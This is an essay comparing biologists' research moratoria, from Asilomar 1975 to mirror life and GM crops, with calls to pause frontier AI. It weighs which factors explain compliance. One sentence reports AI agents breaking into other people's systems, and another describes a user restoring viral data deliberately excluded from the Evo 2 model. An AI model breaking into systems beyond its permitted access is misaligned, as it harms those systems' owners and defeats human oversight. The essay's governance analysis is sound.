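The NIH paid for most of the research on recombinant DNA in the United States and made its 1976 guidelines a condition of its grants, so almost every biologist had to follow them. The NIH still has this power. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how the NIH issued guidance in 2025 to carry out President Trump's restrictions on risky biological research. Nobody has comparable power over frontier AI, because the companies raise their own money. A government that wanted similar influence would need another source of it, such as control over the supply of chips.

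But nobody enforced the moratorium of 1974, so control of grants can't explain it. Grace attributes it mostly to informal pressure among scientists. She also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspected that the field's small size had helped and that commercial pressure would make such an agreement harder today. Companies were free to ignore the NIH's guidelines but followed them more strictly than most universities did, since they had more money for safety and good reasons to avoid an accident. So companies can accept rules about how to do the work, even when commercial interests make it hard to stop.

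How much people would lose by stopping their work explains their reaction to a warning better than commercial value alone. Mirror life had almost no commercial value, and the warning about it met only mild objections. Experiments on bird flu had no commercial use either, as the historian Matthew Cobb points out in the Los Angeles Review of Books, but they caused one of the most bitter disputes in biology. Virologists had grants, laboratories and careers to lose, whereas a ban on mirror bacteria threatened hardly anyone's.

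AI is an extreme case by that measure. The 2023 letter asked companies to suspend work on their most important future products, and each company had reason to fear that a rival would carry on. A biologist who waited seven months in 1974 might have lost credit for a discovery, but a company that waits that long may lose customers and its best staff and fall behind its rivals. It also can't easily tell whether they have stopped too.

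### Narrow requests and missing proof

The 2023 letter was as narrow as Berg's in one respect. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stresses that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" and left most AI research alone. But these few companies were building a general technology, and their customers wanted the increase in ability that the letter asked the companies to postpone. Adamala and colleagues could tell chemists that they would still have mirror molecules. Advocates of specialised AI can offer a tool that finds drugs, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a system that can do any office job.

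Proof of harm explains very little of the difference. Biologists stopped work on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria before either had hurt anyone, whereas AI companies continued after their own agents had broken into other people's systems. A danger also doesn't have to be close for biologists to act on it. According to Grace, David Baltimore recalled that the scientists at Asilomar spent little time on anything five or more years away, but the mirror life group asked for a ban on something that might take decades to build.

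Biologists may find an unproven danger easier to accept when it resembles one they know. Grace thought that a new disease, even an artificial one, would still require gloves, quarantine and hospitals. People have no comparable experience of a machine taking power from them, so to accept the AI warning, they must believe in a disaster that is unfamiliar as well as unproven.

Whether a halt had a stated end doesn't explain who complied either. The 1974 signatories had called for a conference, so everyone knew roughly when they would reconsider. The 2023 letter set only a minimum length, and according to its FAQ, the necessary rules would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". But the proposed ban on mirror life is even more open-ended, since it has no end date and may never be lifted.

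What AI developers would lose by stopping, combined with their fear that others won't stop, is the explanation that holds up best under these tests. It also explains why the company heads' warning led to a call for coordination instead of an immediate halt.

### A conference in the same place

AI researchers have borrowed from Asilomar several times, beginning with the location. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference there and asked participants to agree on principles for AI. The institute collected suggestions, revised them in small groups and then surveyed everyone. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that all 23 surviving principles had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

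The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) begin by promising that AI will offer "amazing opportunities". Several principles concern the dangers that later led to calls for a slowdown:

- Teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards".
- Countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
- People should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
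- Systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to very rapid growth must be under strict safety and control measures.

The principle on upper limits warns people not to assume that AI will stop improving at some convenient level, though it is easy to misread as a proposal to limit AI. Dan Weld, a signatory and computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the words but was uneasy because he thought they implied that superhuman AI might come very soon. He considered that idea a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy replied, in effect, that computer scientists who design codes always prepare for the worst case.

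The principles contain no moratorium, and the organisers did not publicly explain why. The voting rule is one likely reason, because just over a tenth of the participants could block any proposal, and many participants worked for companies or laboratories building AI. There was also no obvious experiment to stop in 2017, and the institute had spent two years assuring researchers that it did not want to impede AI.

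In biology, the halt came before the conference. Eleven people asked for it without first seeking the agreement of nine-tenths of their field, and the scientists who met in 1975 had to decide how to end it. AI researchers agreed on principles first, at a 2017 meeting, and the request for a pause came six years later, when there was much more to lose. The 2017 meeting used the same setting as the 1975 conference and also sought consensus, but there was no halt in place to make agreement urgent.

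### "Society has hit pause"

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) cited the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care. It also argued that society "has hit pause on other technologies" that might have had catastrophic effects, and a footnote listed human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples.

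These examples show that societies can refuse something scientists are able to do, but they are poor models for a six-month pause. Most people who oppose eugenics don't want it to resume even with better safety rules. The American pause on gain-of-function funding did end, but it lasted three years and didn't settle the dispute. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui made inherited genetic changes in human embryos despite wide agreement that nobody should yet do so. He went to prison and few scientists defended him, which shows that the norm is real even though one person could break it.

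Asilomar was a closer match, and the institute's FAQ cited it in answer to people who doubted that anyone had done such a thing before, adding that the rules had led to "huge progress in biotechnology". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the same argument against people who think safety rules must make a country lose its lead, pointing to decades of research without one documented public health incident. That record shows that biology flourished under the rules, but not that the rules prevented accidents. The danger turned out to be close to non-existent, so the result might have been the same without them.

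*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Asilomar in support of a much broader claim, that scientists may voluntarily accept bans on research. The scientists at Asilomar did accept some bans, including one on cloning DNA from the most dangerous germs. But Grace had warned in 2015 that such small sacrifices were little evidence of whether scientists would have closed down a large part of their field. She noted that many participants wanted to continue their experiments and avoid regulation, and that a significant minority thought science should never be constrained.

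### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025, about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar to discuss what biologists should worry about now. The organisers included the historian Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy. They invited artists, activists, Indigenous groups and many young researchers, partly in response to complaints about who had been left out in 1975. Opponents of self-regulation still objected. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) publicised a statement challenging the meeting's democratic legitimacy.

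Cobb, who attended, heard a scientist offer to drink his own engineered microbe to prove it was safe, as a researcher had done fifty years earlier. The organisers had proposed gain-of-function research as a topic, but participants hardly discussed it.

The 2025 meeting produced 27 "entreaties", or earnest requests, on subjects from biological weapons to AI. Each needed the support of only 10 per cent of those attending, whereas in 2017 a tenth of the participants could block a principle. The 2025 rule lets people say something definite without committing anyone else, while the 2017 rule favours statements that hardly anyone minds.

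Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses the philosophy of language to explain why this matters. The scientists of 1975 promised to limit their own conduct, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. A request calls for someone else to act, so it gives a regulator no promise to adopt. The distinction is useful for AI, where more than a thousand employees asked the government for a way to slow down, while Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. But requests can also work. In his 1974 letter, Berg asked the NIH to set up a committee, and it did.

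AI may be harder to contain than bacteria. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that can write genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of publication, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, a user had added the viral data back and posted the altered model online. The weakened bacteria of the 1970s also proved hardier than their designers believed, but nobody could have restored their strength and distributed them worldwide that quickly.

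### Does the comparison mislead?

Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that Campos told the 2025 meeting that some people remember the original Asilomar conference as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elite's attempt to escape regulation. An advocate who cites Asilomar usually means the favourable account, but the listener may hold one of the others.

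Blue and Hogan (2024) are the most critical. In *Getting democracy wrong*, they argue that the Future of Life Institute copied the worst part of Asilomar, which let the people who develop a technology decide what the public should worry about. They also think the AI meeting lacked an advantage of the original, because people with a financial interest in AI dominated it, whereas publicly funded scientists had led the 1975 meeting. Berg had warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this approach. Many who returned to Asilomar in 2000 had already judged the old model out of date, because commercial interests had grown and the dispute over genetically modified food had shown that promises of containment did not settle the public's other concerns.

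Their point about money is convincing. They are less persuasive when they contrast the laboratory hazards that biologists understood with the speculative dangers that AI researchers discuss. Participants in 1975 also called their fears speculative, and most had no training in epidemiology or infectious disease.

In *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, makes a similar complaint about the 2017 meeting. He calls its principles "weak and speculative", though he thinks the meeting was more inclusive than its predecessor. He recalls Senator Ted Kennedy saying of the biologists in 1975, "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

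Another objection is that the famous conference did less than people suppose. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes the scientists' self-policing as a small part of a long public negotiation. Cambridge was one of at least seven American cities that debated their own rules, and it required regular laboratory inspections, which the federal government did not. On this view, AI risk advocates should copy the city council as well as the scientists, and the company heads' request for legislation follows the history more closely than a voluntary pause would.

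*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) defends analogies on grounds that also apply to biology. A comparison can suggest ideas or warn of mistakes even when two fields differ greatly, though copying a policy directly from one to the other requires a much closer match. AI researchers can therefore learn from Asilomar to plan a restart before they stop, but they can't infer from it that their competitors will stop as well.

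### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops are a less comfortable precedent for restraint than the cases so far, in which it seemed to sacrifice little. From late 1998 the European Union approved no new modified crops for more than five years, while supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own products. In 2002 Zambia refused American maize during a food shortage because some of it was genetically modified. A large review by the American National Academies in 2016 found no good evidence that the modified foods on sale were more dangerous to health than ordinary ones.

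Golden Rice is the best-known example of the harm done by opposition to genetically modified crops. Scientists announced it in 2000 as a way to provide vitamin A, at a time when deficiency was blinding an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year. The Philippines did not approve it for farmers until 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. Campaigners were not responsible for all of the delay, since the first version contained too little of the nutrient and breeders later struggled with poor yields. Vitamin capsules also helped many of the same children. But opposition and the strict rules it encouraged made the work slower and more expensive.

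This case complicates the comparison because the opponents won in Europe despite having nearly every disadvantage in the table. They objected to a whole method of breeding, many were outsiders, they rarely said what evidence would satisfy them, and large companies stood to lose money. Critics called them anti-science, and often still do. So a movement can sometimes stop a technology even if it has a reputation for being anti-technology, and winning scientists' respect is separate from changing policy.

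What people lose when a technology is stopped can still explain the European result, because European shoppers had little to lose. They had plenty of other food and saw little benefit in crops that mainly saved farmers work. The people who might have gained most from Golden Rice lived elsewhere. AI is different because more than a billion people already use it, and many would notice if it stopped improving.

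The dispute over modified crops also shows why the conditions for ending a halt matter, even if they don't make people comply. Biologists had planned from the start to revise the rules on recombinant DNA, and they relaxed them as reassuring evidence arrived. Opponents of modified crops had no such plan, and twenty years of evidence changed few of their minds. An AI pause with no agreed test for ending it could also persist despite reassuring evidence, and the losses might include medicines.

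Restraint can also backfire. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep new findings about nuclear fission out of print so that Germany could not use them. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, took this as proof that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder to pursue one. A laboratory that suddenly stops publishing about AI might alert its rivals in the same way.

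### Three famous cases

Three cases are too few to show which of seven factors matters most. Even if each factor were only a yes or no, there would be 128 combinations, and the biological cases cover three of them. The factors also tend to occur together. For instance, research with little commercial value is more likely to depend on public money, so it is hard to tell which of the two made a pause easier.

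The cases are also not independent, because some of the same scientists took part in more than one. Biologists' apparent habit of restraint may partly be the habit of a few dozen people who remembered that restraint had worked before.

Even one of these cases is enough to show that scientists can stop valuable work before anyone is hurt without ruining their field. But the cases can't show how often such attempts succeed, because people remember the famous ones. A fairer test would count every serious call for restraint in biology, including those that colleagues ignored and those they accepted so quietly that nobody wrote about them. If Berg had simply dropped his experiment after Pollack's telephone call in 1971, the call would probably have been forgotten.
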